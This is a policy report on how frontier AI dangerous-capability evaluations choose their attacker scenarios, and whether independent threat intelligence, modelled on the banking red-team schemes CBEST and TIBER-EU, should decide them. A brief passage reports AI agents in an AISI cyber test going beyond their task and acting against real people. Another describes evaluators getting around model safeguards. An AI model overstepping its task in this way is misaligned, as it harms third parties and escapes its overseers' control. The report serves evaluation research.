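# Letting independent threat intelligence decide what frontier model evaluations test

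## What is being tested, and what threat intelligence is

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them test whether new models could help someone cause severe harm, above all through cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons. Some government institutes and outside organisations do the same. Because nobody can test for harm in general, someone has to decide who the attacker is, what they want, what they start with and how they proceed. The result holds for that attacker, but it may mean very little for one who is richer, more patient or takes a different route.

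Financial regulators have faced the same problem in testing banks' defences. Under the British scheme CBEST and the European framework TIBER-EU, a provider that studies real attacks largely decides which attackers the test imitates, and its role is separate from the testers'. It is an open question whether evaluations of AI models would benefit from dividing the work in the same way.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the choice with a bank vault. A bank that hires a team to try to break in must first decide which kind of burglar it fears. It gives the team lockpicks and rope if it fears a cat burglar, or personnel files if it fears a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault. In the second case, lockpicks would only make the staff suspicious. If the bank picks the wrong burglar, the team fails to open the vault and the bank thinks it is safer than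 it is.

### The vocabulary

The burglar is a threat actor, meaning a person, group or state that might carry out an attack. A threat model is a stated account of who might cause a harm, by what route and with what help from the AI model. CSET's definition starts instead from the AI system and its weaknesses, but its threat model serves the same purpose, which is to set which tests are in scope and what counts as a harmful output. A scenario is the specific attacker, aim, starting conditions and route that one test represents, so a single threat model can lead to many scenarios.

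Threat intelligence is analysed evidence about who attacks, why, with what resources and by what methods. A threat model can be written without such evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from the security firm Mandiant. Across some 500,000 hours of incident investigations, the median intruder in 2025 had spent 14 days inside a network before anyone noticed. A scenario writer can cite that figure to justify allowing two weeks for an intrusion. Zhang notes that the figure excludes preparation before the break-in, which may leave hardly any traces.

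Elicitation is the work testers do to get a model to show its full ability. They may rewrite prompts, retrain the model on relevant examples (fine-tuning), get around its safeguards, or build software that gives it tools and feeds its output back to it (scaffolding). A model that fails under weak elicitation may still succeed for an attacker who tries harder.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help with, tasks that could cause severe harm. A misuse evaluation tests how much help a person with harmful aims could get from the model with its safeguards in place. Two products from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show the difference. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must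 apply for Mythos. In June 2026, Anthropic found that an earlier version, Mythos 5, scored far higher than an older model, Opus 4.8, on tests of skills such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its safeguards detected cyber requests and passed them to that older model. Whether the model counts as dangerous at hacking therefore depends on whether the attacker is assumed to have got past the safeguards.

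### Four kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind is the automated task. LAB-Bench, for instance, puts more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions about biology research to a model, some of which ask it to interpret a figure. A computer marks the answers. There is scarcely an attacker in such a test at all: every question arrives well phrased, and nobody misreads the answer or gives up halfway. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* concedes that the method does not mirror real use and warns against drawing strong claims from it alone. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute, which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025.)

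Tests on simulated networks come closer to a real attack. In the simplest, testers hide a "flag" on a target computer and see whether the model can find it. Larger versions, called cyber ranges, imitate a whole organisation. AISI's hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) reports that the model has a connection to the network but no login credentials. Its only goal is to gain administrative control of the research systems, and it has no human helper. Automated protection runs on the machines, but no security team is watching. Each of these details is an assumption about the attacker or the victim. One was wrong in practice, because a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

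In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. AISI's testers either work through the defined steps of a scenario or start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model can get. This simulates an attacker roughly as skilled and well equipped as the testers AISI has hired, and AISI usually tests each scenario only once.

Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. Zhang describes one from March 2026 where novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. In these trials, the recruited participants stand in for attackers for the length of the study.

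*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two results that show how much an evaluation's findings depend on the task. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. In a trial with 153 participants who had to do multistage laboratory work by hand, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many finished. These findings are compatible because the first study tested only written planning, while the second tested the laboratory work itself. A reader who saw only one of them would come away either alarmed or reassured, depending on which it was.

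The results of one kind of test can also determine whether another is run. In the tiered approach that AISI was piloting, quick automated tests come first, and only surprising or worrying results lead to red-teaming and uplift trials. AISI considered it an open question how often the quick tests miss something. If the quick tests are designed around the wrong attacker, the slower tests that might have exposed the mistake may never happen.

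### What the models can do in late 2026

Frontier models became much more capable of cyberattacks in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had beaten Zero Energy, which has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. According to Zorz, the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

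OpenAI had already drawn a similar conclusion. In September, according to OODAloop, it classified Astra as "Critical", making it the first model to reach that category. OpenAI explained in August that its policy reserves the label for models that can, without human help, either find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

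*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, appears to conflict with this. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but that its abilities did not extend to "fully hardened targets". The model also scored only 52% on tasks that involve evading detection. AISI calls Zero Energy hardened too, and the same model broke it every time. The two organisations probably mean different things by "hardened". Zero Energy had no human defenders, ran on older software patches, had some protections switched off, and lacked the cloud services that most real companies use. GPT-6 Astra's ability to attack a hardened target therefore depends on the target and who is defending it.

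Biology and chemistry are less advanced, because an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. In June, Anthropic had called the same judgement much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help one kind of attacker, well-resourced threat actors.

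### How a description of the attacker shapes a test

CSIS describes each attacker as already having some of the resources needed to cause a particular harm, such as money, skill, equipment or contacts. The model adds to these. A test should measure whether it adds what the attacker was missing, which depends on who the attacker is.

Zhang's paper, a master's project at Tsinghua University, turns this into a form with six fields: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. One worked example is a group of five criminals with between $50,000 and $1 million, less than a week, attack tools that anyone can buy, and little knowledge of their target. These details determine much of the test, which should measure whether the model speeds up research on the target and lowers the expertise that an attack requires. The test should run over several continuous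 sessions, because a small group in a hurry would work that way. If the attackers can build software around a model but cannot retrain it, evaluators should elicit its capabilities with scaffolding and without fine-tuning.

Zhang cites a category from the research organisation RAND that describes a poorer and more patient attacker, one person proficient in information security with a few weeks and up to $10,000. At the median costs on Zero Energy's published runs, $10,000 would pay for about 59 attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra, or 23 with the slower GPT-6 Astra at $429 each, so money is hardly the obstacle. Safeguards may well be, because a lone attacker with an ordinary account would run into them, whereas AISI had switched them off. A test of this attacker that capped spending but left the safeguards off would therefore restrict the wrong thing.

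Zhang compares the criminals with a lone graduate researcher who has real expertise and several months but almost no money. Zhang points out that both could be called "moderately capable", a description too vague to show that they need different tests. An evaluation based on the researcher should use expert participants and long planning tasks, while one based on the criminals should test how well the model fills gaps in their knowledge.

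Filling in the form still takes judgement, and nobody has yet shown that using it improves evaluations. Zhang's own example is inconsistent, rating the criminals' skill with AI as "intermediate" in the text but one level higher, "advanced", in the code beside it. On Zhang's scale, an intermediate actor runs a copy of the model, and an advanced one builds automated workflows around it. A tester who followed the text would therefore leave out much of the scaffolding needed to match the rating in the code.

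Imitating a real attacker closely can also be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which the institute gave AI agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and tightened internet access before it resumed most of its testing.

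### Two kinds of independence

When evaluators call a test independent, they generally mean that the testers do not work for the developer. The usual argument for this is that a company has reasons to want a reassuring result. AISI argues that outside testers gain legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for". On this view, the outside testers both choose what to test and run the tests.

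The evaluation organisation METR works in much the same way. In September 2026 METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement with Anthropic. It relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and added a few tests of its own, among them an open-ended research task. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR (2026) disclosed the same terms for Mythos 5.2 in November. This is real independence from the developer, if a qualified one. It involves no separation between the people who decide what to test and the people who test. (The subject was the models' skill at AI research, so there was no attacker to describe, but the division of roles would look the same if there had been.)

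Making the scenario writer independent of the testers addresses a different problem from making the testers independent of the developer. Whoever pays them, testers may favour attacks that they know, that they can build in the time available and that a computer can score. Moving a test to an outside organisation removes the developer's interest in the outcome but does not change this preference. Conversely, a developer could buy scenarios from a first-rate threat intelligence provider, give them to its own staff, and still get a flattering result because the staff made little effort to elicit the model's capabilities.

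Zero Energy falls somewhere in between. AISI is independent of OpenAI, and it built the range with help from the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped to review the security architecture. In SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, AISI thanks the firm for its work in "designing and building" earlier ranges. Outside help of this kind probably makes a simulated company more realistic. But SpecterOps offers to tailor its custom scenarios to the customer's objectives, and a customer that sets the objectives keeps much of the choice of attacker.

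## How CBEST and TIBER-EU separate threat intelligence from testing

*CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the Bank of England's guide for participating firms, dates the scheme to 2014. The Bank runs CBEST with the Financial Conduct Authority, which also supervises British financial firms. The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018, according to its *Services Procurement Guidelines*. The version described here is the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), revised that January. Each authority decides whether to adopt this template, and those that do publish their own editions, such as TIBER-NL in the Netherlands.

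Both schemes go further than an ordinary penetration test, in which specialists look for technical flaws, often in a single system. Their intelligence-led tests imitate a whole attack on a firm, including its staff and procedures. The tests take place on the systems the firm uses every day, and the people who defend those systems do not know about them. The ECB treats one test every three years as normal.

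The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) now requires some firms to undergo such tests, which it calls threat-led penetration tests. The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), in force since July 2025. By default, the requirement covers systemically important banks, the central institutions that record who owns securities or stand between the two sides of a trade, and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years. It also covers the largest trading venues, electronic money companies and insurers. An authority can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test, and it can extend the requirement to other kinds of firm.

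The regulation copies TIBER-EU's method, phases and division of roles almost unchanged. A firm can therefore meet its legal duty by following TIBER-EU wherever the two are consistent.

### The people involved

A TIBER-EU test involves five groups. The tested firm appoints a control team of a few staff members to manage the test. Apart from the board, they are normally the only people in the firm who know about it. The staff who defend the firm's systems form the blue team and learn of the test only when the attack is over. The firm hires a threat intelligence provider to write the scenarios and engages testers to carry out the attack. The authority assigns a test manager, who follows every stage and approves the main documents.

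The firm remains responsible for the test and its risks. The ECB strongly encourages authorities to choose test managers who do not also supervise the firm, because it wants the firm to treat the test as a chance to learn.

### One test from start to finish

The test begins with a letter from the authority. The firm then has three months to deliver a project plan and six months to finish its preparations. The test manager checks the plan and the membership of the control team.

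**Scope.** The firm lists its critical or important functions, meaning those whose failure would seriously harm its finances, services or legal compliance, and decides which to test. For each computer system behind those functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective that the testers must try to reach, such as gaining the ability to alter data on a payments system. The control team must discuss the flags with the test manager. The provider and the testers also comment if the firm has already hired them. The board approves the finished scope document, and the authority validates it.

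This step limits the intelligence provider before it starts work. The provider will describe who might attack and how, but the firm has already largely decided what the attackers will target. Two rules loosen this limit a little. The European Commission tells firms to consider any available threat intelligence about a function when they set the scope, and the control team and test manager may change the flags after the provider has reported.

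The control team chooses both the threat intelligence provider and the testers. The provider must supply at least two people, a manager with five years' experience in threat intelligence and a colleague with two. The testers need a team of at least three, also led by someone with five years' experience. Neither may have a conflict of interest, and the intelligence staff may not work on the firm's defences at the same time. The control team sends the test manager evidence that the candidates meet these requirements. If the authority thinks a candidate falls short, the firm cannot sign the contract, but the authority does not recommend companies. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Guidance for Service Provider Procurement* (2025) also urges firms to change providers for every test, because a new one brings different research routines and methods.

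**Gathering intelligence.** The ECB suggests allowing roughly four to six weeks from the first research to the finished intelligence report. The provider collects threat intelligence on the relevant attackers and target intelligence on the firm. Target intelligence is what an attacker could find out about the firm from outside, such as leaked passwords, exposed software or careless posts by employees.

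Where a country has a "generic threat landscape" report, an overview of who attacks its financial sector and how, the provider can build on it. The ECB highly recommends such reports but does not require them. The firm also gives the provider a business and technical overview of each system in scope, its own current threat assessment and examples of recent attacks. If the firm has its own analysts, the provider may consult them. The ECB's reason is efficiency, since a real attacker may prepare for months and the provider has only weeks. As a result, part of what is meant to be an outside view comes from the firm itself.

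The provider drafts a long list of scenarios from this material. The scenarios must differ in their attackers and methods, and together they must cover every function in scope. The provider then presents them for selection at a meeting with the control team, the testers and the test manager.

The control team lead, an employee of the tested firm, then selects at least three. The lead is not free to choose on any grounds. The European Commission lists what the choice must rest on:

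- the provider's recommendation, and how far each scenario rests on threat intelligence
- the test manager's input
- the testers' expert judgement of whether a scenario is feasible
- the size, complexity and risk profile of the firm

The ECB adds "strategic criteria" that are not in the regulation, such as which scenarios earlier tests used and how much help the testers would need.

The provider writes the targeted threat intelligence report, which describes the firm's likely attackers and details each selected scenario from first entry to final objective. The testers, the control team and the test manager comment on the draft. The control team submits the final version, and the test manager approves it on the authority's behalf.

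The required contents of this report restrict the firm's choice more than the selection meeting does. At least three scenarios must concern the attackers with the highest threat severity scores, so a firm that wanted an easy test could not simply pick the three mildest attackers. The provider writes the profiles on which those scores are based. The scenarios must also include one that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information.

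**The testers' plan.** Over roughly the next two or three weeks, the testers turn the scenarios into a plan of attack. For each scenario, they name the simulated attacker, its motives, the target systems, the flags, the expected route and the timetable. The provider comments on the plan, as do the control team and the test manager, who must both approve it.

Threat intelligence leaves the testers a good deal of freedom over the method, but less over the attacker and the aim. The ECB asks them to prepare several options for each stage in case one fails, and to combine the techniques of various relevant attackers instead of re-enacting a past attack.

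The active testing phase, in which the testers carry out the attack, lasts at least twelve weeks. The testers report to the control team and the test manager every week. The ECB does not regard the scenarios as "a prescriptive playbook", so testers who meet an obstacle may look for another way to the flag. The control team and the test manager must consent to any change to the approved plan. The threat intelligence provider supplies fresh intelligence when the control team asks for it.

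If a member of staff catches the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test manager must validate. As a last resort, the testers can continue by working openly with the defenders, which is called purple teaming. The control team, the provider, the testers and the test manager decide together when the active phase ends.

In the closure phase, the testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders, who learn of the test only at this stage, compare that report with their own record of events and must deliver their account within ten weeks of the end of the attack. In the same ten weeks, the two teams replay the attack step by step and discuss what else could have happened. The firm then writes a summary and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. Once the authority has approved both, it issues an attestation, which certifies that the firm carried out the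 test according to the rules but does not grade the firm as pass or fail.

The summary must list the selected scenarios, any significant departure from the intelligence report, and any departure from the testers' plan. The authority can therefore trace a result back through the plan to the evidence.

### Scenario-X

Threat intelligence is mostly evidence about attacks that have already happened, so a test based only on it would prepare a firm for past attacks. TIBER-EU therefore allows one of the selected scenarios, called scenario-X, to be "non-threat-led", meaning it doesn't have to be based on intelligence about a real threat actor.

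The ECB gives several reasons for including a forward-looking scenario. The provider may expect attackers to use methods not yet seen in use. Conventional methods may have little chance of reaching a flag, in which case a real attacker would try something new. A scenario may also matter greatly to a particular firm even though no known attacker has tried it. The European Commission describes the scenario as "potentially fictive" but requires it to have high predictive or similar value, given how threats to the firm are likely to develop.

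With Scenario-X, the intelligence provider normally still chooses what to test. The provider can draft the scenario from professional knowledge and research, without having to cite a precedent, and describes it in the same report as the other scenarios. In a test with three scenarios, at least two must still be based on evidence.

As an exception, if nobody specified a scenario-X during the intelligence phase, the test manager, the control team and the testers can agree to turn an existing scenario into one during the attack. The ECB does not list the threat intelligence provider among those who must agree, so the testers can move one scenario away from the intelligence if the firm and the authority consent.

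### Leg-ups

A leg-up is help that the control team gives the testers so they can continue an attack. It may be information, such as how an internal system works, or access to a system or network.

If the testers spend several weeks trying to enter a bank's network and fail, the control team can give them a leg-up, which is the kind of access a successful intruder would have had. The testers then continue the attack from inside. Without the leg-up, the bank would learn something about its outer defences but not what an intruder could do once past them.

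According to the ECB, a leg-up is meant to make up for the fact that testers work under tighter constraints than attackers. An attacker may study a bank for months and can break the law to do so, while the provider and the testers have limited time and money and must stay within legal and ethical limits. Knowledge of a firm's internal network is often the hardest thing to obtain legitimately.

The rules are meant to keep this help from deciding the result. The control team may not hand over a flag directly or switch off security controls. The testers' plan lists the leg-ups they may need and by when, and the control team prepares these in advance so that it can provide them without alerting the defenders. Both the control team and the test manager must approve unplanned leg-ups. The European Commission defines leg-ups more narrowly than the ECB does, as help for testers who cannot advance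 on their own and have no reasonable alternative.

The firm can also give the testers information about the systems and people in a scenario before the attack begins. The ECB calls this a "grey box" test, unlike a "black box" test, in which the testers start with no inside knowledge. It requires that anything the firm gives the provider be information that an advanced attacker with more time and no scruples could have discovered.

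That condition is a matter of judgement. When the control team lets the testers past a barrier, it assumes that a real attacker would have got past it eventually, and the test cannot show whether that is true. If the testers reach a flag after a leg-up, the result shows only what an intruder could do from that point on, so it matters that the testers' report and the firm's summary both have to list the leg-ups.

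### Whether one company may do both jobs

TIBER-EU always requires the threat intelligence provider to come from outside the firm, but external testers are only "strongly encouraged". The firm may use its own staff as testers in exceptional circumstances if the test manager agrees. The ECB prefers external testers because internal teams may have grown used to the firm's systems and people. Internal testers also know what the firm's defences can detect, which a real attacker might not.

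DORA makes the same distinction in law. Article 27, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2022), lets some firms use internal testers but requires all firms to get their threat intelligence from an external provider. The authority must first verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and carrying out the test. The firm must also bring in external testers for every third test, and a team that mixes internal and external testers counts as internal. The largest banks, those that DORA treats as significant, may not use internal testers at all.

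Under the ECB's procurement guidance, firms may buy threat intelligence and testing from the same external company if separate teams deliver them. The company must guarantee "strict separation" between the teams, and the testers may not "unduly" influence the intelligence report before the intelligence team hands it over.

The European Commission turns this into binding conditions. The company's intelligence staff and testers must be separate from each other on the same test. The intelligence staff may not report to the testers, but the conditions do not restrict whom the testers report to. The main concern seems to be that testers could pressure the people who write the scenarios. The wording does not obviously prevent both teams from reporting to the same director, who would have an interest in keeping the client.

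In exceptional circumstances, a firm may hire a provider or testers that do not meet one or more of these requirements, if it takes suitable measures against the resulting risks and records those measures. The Commission explains this exception by referring to firms that cannot find providers who meet all the criteria, and the authority can still block the contract. The exception also covers the requirement to separate the two teams, though waiving that separation would probably be hard to justify.

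### The equivalent roles in CBEST

CBEST divides the work the same way. A Control Group manages the test inside the firm. A threat intelligence service provider profiles the likely attackers and creates the scenarios, and a penetration testing service provider carries them out. Both companies need CBEST accreditation, and CREST oversees accreditation and certification for the scheme.

The Bank of England asks for evidence-based profiles of attackers who could reasonably be expected to target the firm. It describes a "golden thread" that links the test to the threats against the firm's activities and to the possible effect on the wider economy. The intelligence provider also rates how mature the firm's own threat intelligence is, and the testers rate how well the firm detects and responds to an attack.

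| | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts a test | The authority, under a legal duty or with a willing firm | The regulator, or the firm in consultation with it |
| Who writes the scenarios | A threat intelligence provider, always external | A threat intelligence service provider, an accredited independent company |
| Who settles which ones to use | The firm's control team lead selects at least three | The firm approves the provider's scenarios |
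| Who carries them out | Testers, normally external | A penetration testing service provider, an accredited independent company |
| One company in both roles | Allowed, with separate teams | The guide describes each provider as "an independent company" |
| Intelligence phase (rough guide) | 4 to 6 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Testing phase | 2 to 3 weeks of planning, then at least 12 weeks of attack | About 14 weeks, including planning and review |
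| What the authority does with the result | Certifies that the test followed the rules; may also use it in supervision | Forms a view of the firm's cyber security |

The phrase "an independent company" suggests that separate companies handle threat intelligence and testing. But it may only mean that the company is independent of the tested firm, so it does not rule out a single company with two teams.

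The schemes differ more clearly in the role they give supervisors. The regulator leads CBEST with a team that includes both supervisors and cyber specialists. It can order a test after an incident, and it oversees the repairs after testing. A British firm therefore knows from the start that its supervisor will see how it performed. Under TIBER-EU, each authority decides whether supervisors take part.

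CBEST also allows about twice as long for intelligence as TIBER-EU does. The Bank warns firms not to treat its figures as a fixed plan, and the phases often overlap, so the difference may be smaller in practice.

### Where the separation stops

Neither scheme fully separates the people who write the scenarios from the people who carry them out. The clearest example is that testers have a say on whether a scenario is feasible. In TIBER-EU, their judgement is one of the grounds for selecting a scenario. In CBEST, the Bank of England expects them to comment during the intelligence phase so that the proposed scenarios "will be executable". The Bank also expects the intelligence provider to keep its analysis in line with the test plan.

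Feasibility is a reasonable criterion for selecting scenarios, because the attack takes place on live systems, within the law and within a few months, and the firm learns nothing from a scenario that nobody can carry out. But judgments of feasibility depend partly on who makes them. Testers who lack a particular skill are likely to rate a scenario that needs it as less feasible than others would. Their preference for attacks they know can therefore still affect which scenarios are chosen at the selection meeting, even though somebody else drew up the list. Leg-ups reduce this bias to some extent, because a scenario that looks hopeless from outside the network may become practical once the control team agrees to help with the first step.

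The ban on "undue" influence has to be read alongside these rules. The European Commission wants the testers to give feedback on the draft intelligence report, and the ECB encourages them to do so to enrich it. Testers help when they point out that a scenario relies on a system the bank no longer uses, but if they argue for replacing a difficult attacker with a familiar one, they are doing what the separation is supposed to prevent. Both would be offered as feedback in the same meeting, and the test manager has to tell them apart.

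After the hand-over, the provider and testers are supposed to work together. The ECB thinks a "fluid relationship" between them may make the test more valuable, since a real attacker also gathers intelligence along the way. The provider helps develop the attack scenarios, answers new questions during the attack and contributes to the final report. In CBEST, too, it continues to supply intelligence and direction during testing. The separation therefore protects the provider's early decisions about which attackers to list, but does much less to keep the testers' later decisions independent.

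The tested firm has more power over what is tested than either the threat intelligence provider or the testers. It hires the provider, sets the scope, supplies some of the intelligence and selects the scenarios. In the ECB's table of responsibilities, the provider is responsible for creating the scenarios, but the firm's control team is accountable for them. The provider controls the list from which the firm chooses. This limits the firm's choice, because the list has to cover every function in scope and the final scenarios have to include the most serious attackers. Even so, it falls short of letting an independent party decide what the test will be.

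The authority is the main check on the firm, and can refuse to approve the scope, the intelligence report or the testers' plan. If the firm is not conducting a TIBER-EU test "in the right spirit" or is breaking the mandatory rules, the test manager can declare the test invalid. The ECB's examples include a provider or testers who fail to do their jobs as required, strong signs of foul play by anyone involved, and a loss of secrecy. The test manager has to warn the control team lead as early as possible, so that the firm can fix the problem if there is still time. If the firm does not fix it, it may finish the test for its own benefit, but it receives no attestation, and authorities in other countries will not recognise the result.

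## What the financial tests have shown, and what carries over to AI models

Almost all the public evidence about these tests comes from summaries by the authorities that run them. *TIBER-NL Test Summary*, a template from the Dutch central bank (DNB), requires firms to leave detailed technical findings out of even the summary they send their supervisors. The public sees a list of common weaknesses, usually without numbers.

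### What the testers found

Britain publishes the most. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) draws on 13 assessments of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructure such as payment systems. It groups the weaknesses that testers exploited into five areas:

- **Infrastructure and data:** unpatched or inconsistently configured systems, and stored data with weak encryption.
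- **Identity and access:** weak passwords, passwords saved in plain text, and accounts with more access than their owners needed.
- **Detection and response:** badly tuned monitoring that missed the early stages of an attack or the removal of data.
- **Networks:** too few internal barriers, for example between systems under development and those in daily use.
- **Staff:** employees who fell for deceptive messages or kept passwords in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that barely checked who was calling.

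The Bank counted 469 "successful tactics" in the 2025 tests, or about 36 per test. It does not say how many attempts failed, so the figure is not a success rate. It also does not say how often the testers reached their final objective.

The two previous reports describe much the same problems but don't give the number of tests. In 2024 the Bank of England also reported that some critical systems lacked multi-factor authentication, so a password alone was enough to log in. It found other weaknesses that show up only when real defenders are at work. Some firms noticed the testers but could not contain them, and some lacked dedicated incident communication channels, which can let an intruder inside the network watch the defenders coordinate.

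The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) is unusual in listing successes too. Some defenders removed the attackers before they could affect an important service, and some passwords resisted cracking. Firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt the most sophisticated or persistent attackers. The same faults turn up every year, but the Bank does not name the firms and different ones may take part each time, so the repetition does not show that firms ignore their results.

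Germany's experience was similar. In *TIBER-DE*, a Bundesbank presentation, Sinn (2022) reports that testers got into several firms by trying the passwords "Corona21" and "Sommer21" on many accounts. Employees propped doors open when they went out to smoke, and some identified intruders in the building but let them go. Sinn draws the general lesson that an attack can be detected without being stopped.

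Norges Bank's *Financial Infrastructure Report 2026* gives five general lessons from tests in Norway. Systems exposed to the internet were consistently well secured, but the systems behind them were not always. Firms had bought expensive security tools without adapting them properly to their own systems, which may have given them a false sense of security. Firms with fragmented IT were often weaker overall. Deceptive emails, texts and calls could be very hard to detect. The fifth weakness is visible only to someone who can compare tests across firms: many relied on the same security suppliers, so an attack on several firms at once could leave a supplier unable to help them all.

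Other countries publish less. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019), by two central bank officials, reports that every institution designated as critical in the Netherlands had completed a test by 2019, but gives no total. Denmark has run tests since January 2019. Danmarks Nationalbank's *FSOR 2025* (2026) credits them with strengthening the firms involved, but doesn't list the weaknesses found or give the number of tests. The 13 British assessments are the only count in any of these publications.

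### What these results can and cannot show

The results are good evidence that skilled testers imitating real attackers find serious weaknesses, even in large and closely supervised firms. They are also harder to dismiss than firms' self-assessments. Danmarks Nationalbank's survey of the Danish financial sector found generally high resilience, but firms rated themselves and nobody verified the answers. British firms also rate their own threat intelligence as part of CBEST. They rated day-to-day intelligence work among their weakest areas in 2024 and as their strongest in 2025. They may have improved that much in a year, but a different group of firms or more generous scoring would explain the change just as well.

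Hielkema and Kleijmeer, who ran the scheme, conclude that having a separate party write the scenarios improves the test because it counters testers' preference for familiar approaches. Their argument is plausible, but they did not measure whether this separation led the tests to find more.

No public study compares the results of these tests with those of ordinary penetration tests, or with tests whose testers wrote their own scenarios. The published comparisons cover how the tests are designed. *Building cyber resilience in practice* (2026), from Luxembourg's banking association ABBL, describes ordinary penetration tests as usually short, narrow and separate from live systems. If threat-led tests do find more, the reason could be that they last longer, that they use live systems or that the defenders don't know about them.

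Sinn's comparison makes the role of separation look even smaller. It lists threat-led attacks as a feature of red teaming in general. According to Sinn, TIBER adds live systems, external attackers, and common standards that other European authorities recognise.

The weaknesses the tests found are another reason for doubt, because a competent tester can think to try a password like "Sommer21" without an intelligence report. The attackers in the scenarios also change little from year to year. In all three British reports, and in Germany, they were mainly states, organised criminals and insiders, which testers might well have chosen on their own.

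Intelligence may matter more for the details. In 2025 the most frequent CBEST scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived staff or a malicious insider. Some 2023 scenarios combined several attackers, such as criminals who blackmail an employee. The Bank of England values insider and supplier scenarios because they test a firm's controls inside the network, where Norges Bank found security weaker, and not only at its edge. But a tester could think of an insider without any intelligence, and a leg-up can also get a test past the outer defences.

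It is also hard to tell which weaknesses testers found because of the scenario. In *DORA and TLPT testing*, a lecture from the Bank of Finland, Buuri (2026) notes that testers may spot a better route than the planned one during the attack. They may therefore have found a reported weakness partly because of the intelligence provider's work, the firm's help or their own improvisation.

The authorities hold records that might separate these causes. In its *TIBER-EU* (2025) guidance on test summaries, the ECB asks firms to record the scenarios, the leg-ups, which flags the testers captured and what the defenders detected. The early Dutch tests could be especially useful. In the original version of scenario-X, the testers developed one scenario largely by themselves, while the others came from threat intelligence, so some tests may include both kinds, carried out by the same testers against the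 same institution. Comparing the two kinds would be imperfect, because the testers wrote their own scenario after learning about the target from the rest of the test, but it would provide better evidence than anything now public.

The Bank of England seems to believe that results depend on who does the work. Like the ECB, it urges firms to change providers between tests, and it says regulators will ask questions when a firm has not. This supports the concern about testers' habits. But intelligence providers have habits too, so a firm that always used the same one could get familiar scenarios even if that provider were fully independent.

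### How testing a model differs from testing a bank

In a threat-led test of a bank, the bank is the target of the attack, while a model is a tool that someone might use to attack others. Norges Bank's report recommends these tests as a way to protect banks, and it describes models such as Claude Mythos as tools that can help people find and exploit software flaws more quickly.

The intelligence provider therefore has to answer a different question than it would for a bank. With a bank, it asks who might attack and how, and there are records of attacks on other banks. Buuri uses the example of criminals who breached at least two banks in Indonesia, in at least one case by planting a device to get into the cash-machine network. The security firm Group-IB published the details in 2025, and Buuri divides the attack into the same three stages as a test scenario: getting in, moving through the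 network and taking the money.

An evaluator testing a model needs to know who would use it, against whom, and what they could not do without it. Incident reports are less helpful for this because they mostly record what attackers managed to do. The evaluator also needs to know what attackers wanted to do but couldn't, and failed or abandoned plans leave fewer traces.

(There is one case where the developer is in the same position as a bank. If criminals or a foreign state might break into the company to steal the model, a test like CBEST would need little adaptation. But it would be a test of the company's security and would not reveal what the model can do.)

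A bank test measures how well the firm identifies, prevents and responds to attacks, as Danmarks Nationalbank's *TIBER-DK/TLPT* page explains. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what the model can do, and there may be no defender. If good testers spend months trying to get into a bank and fail, that is evidence that its defences work. But a model may fail a task because the evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit the ability.

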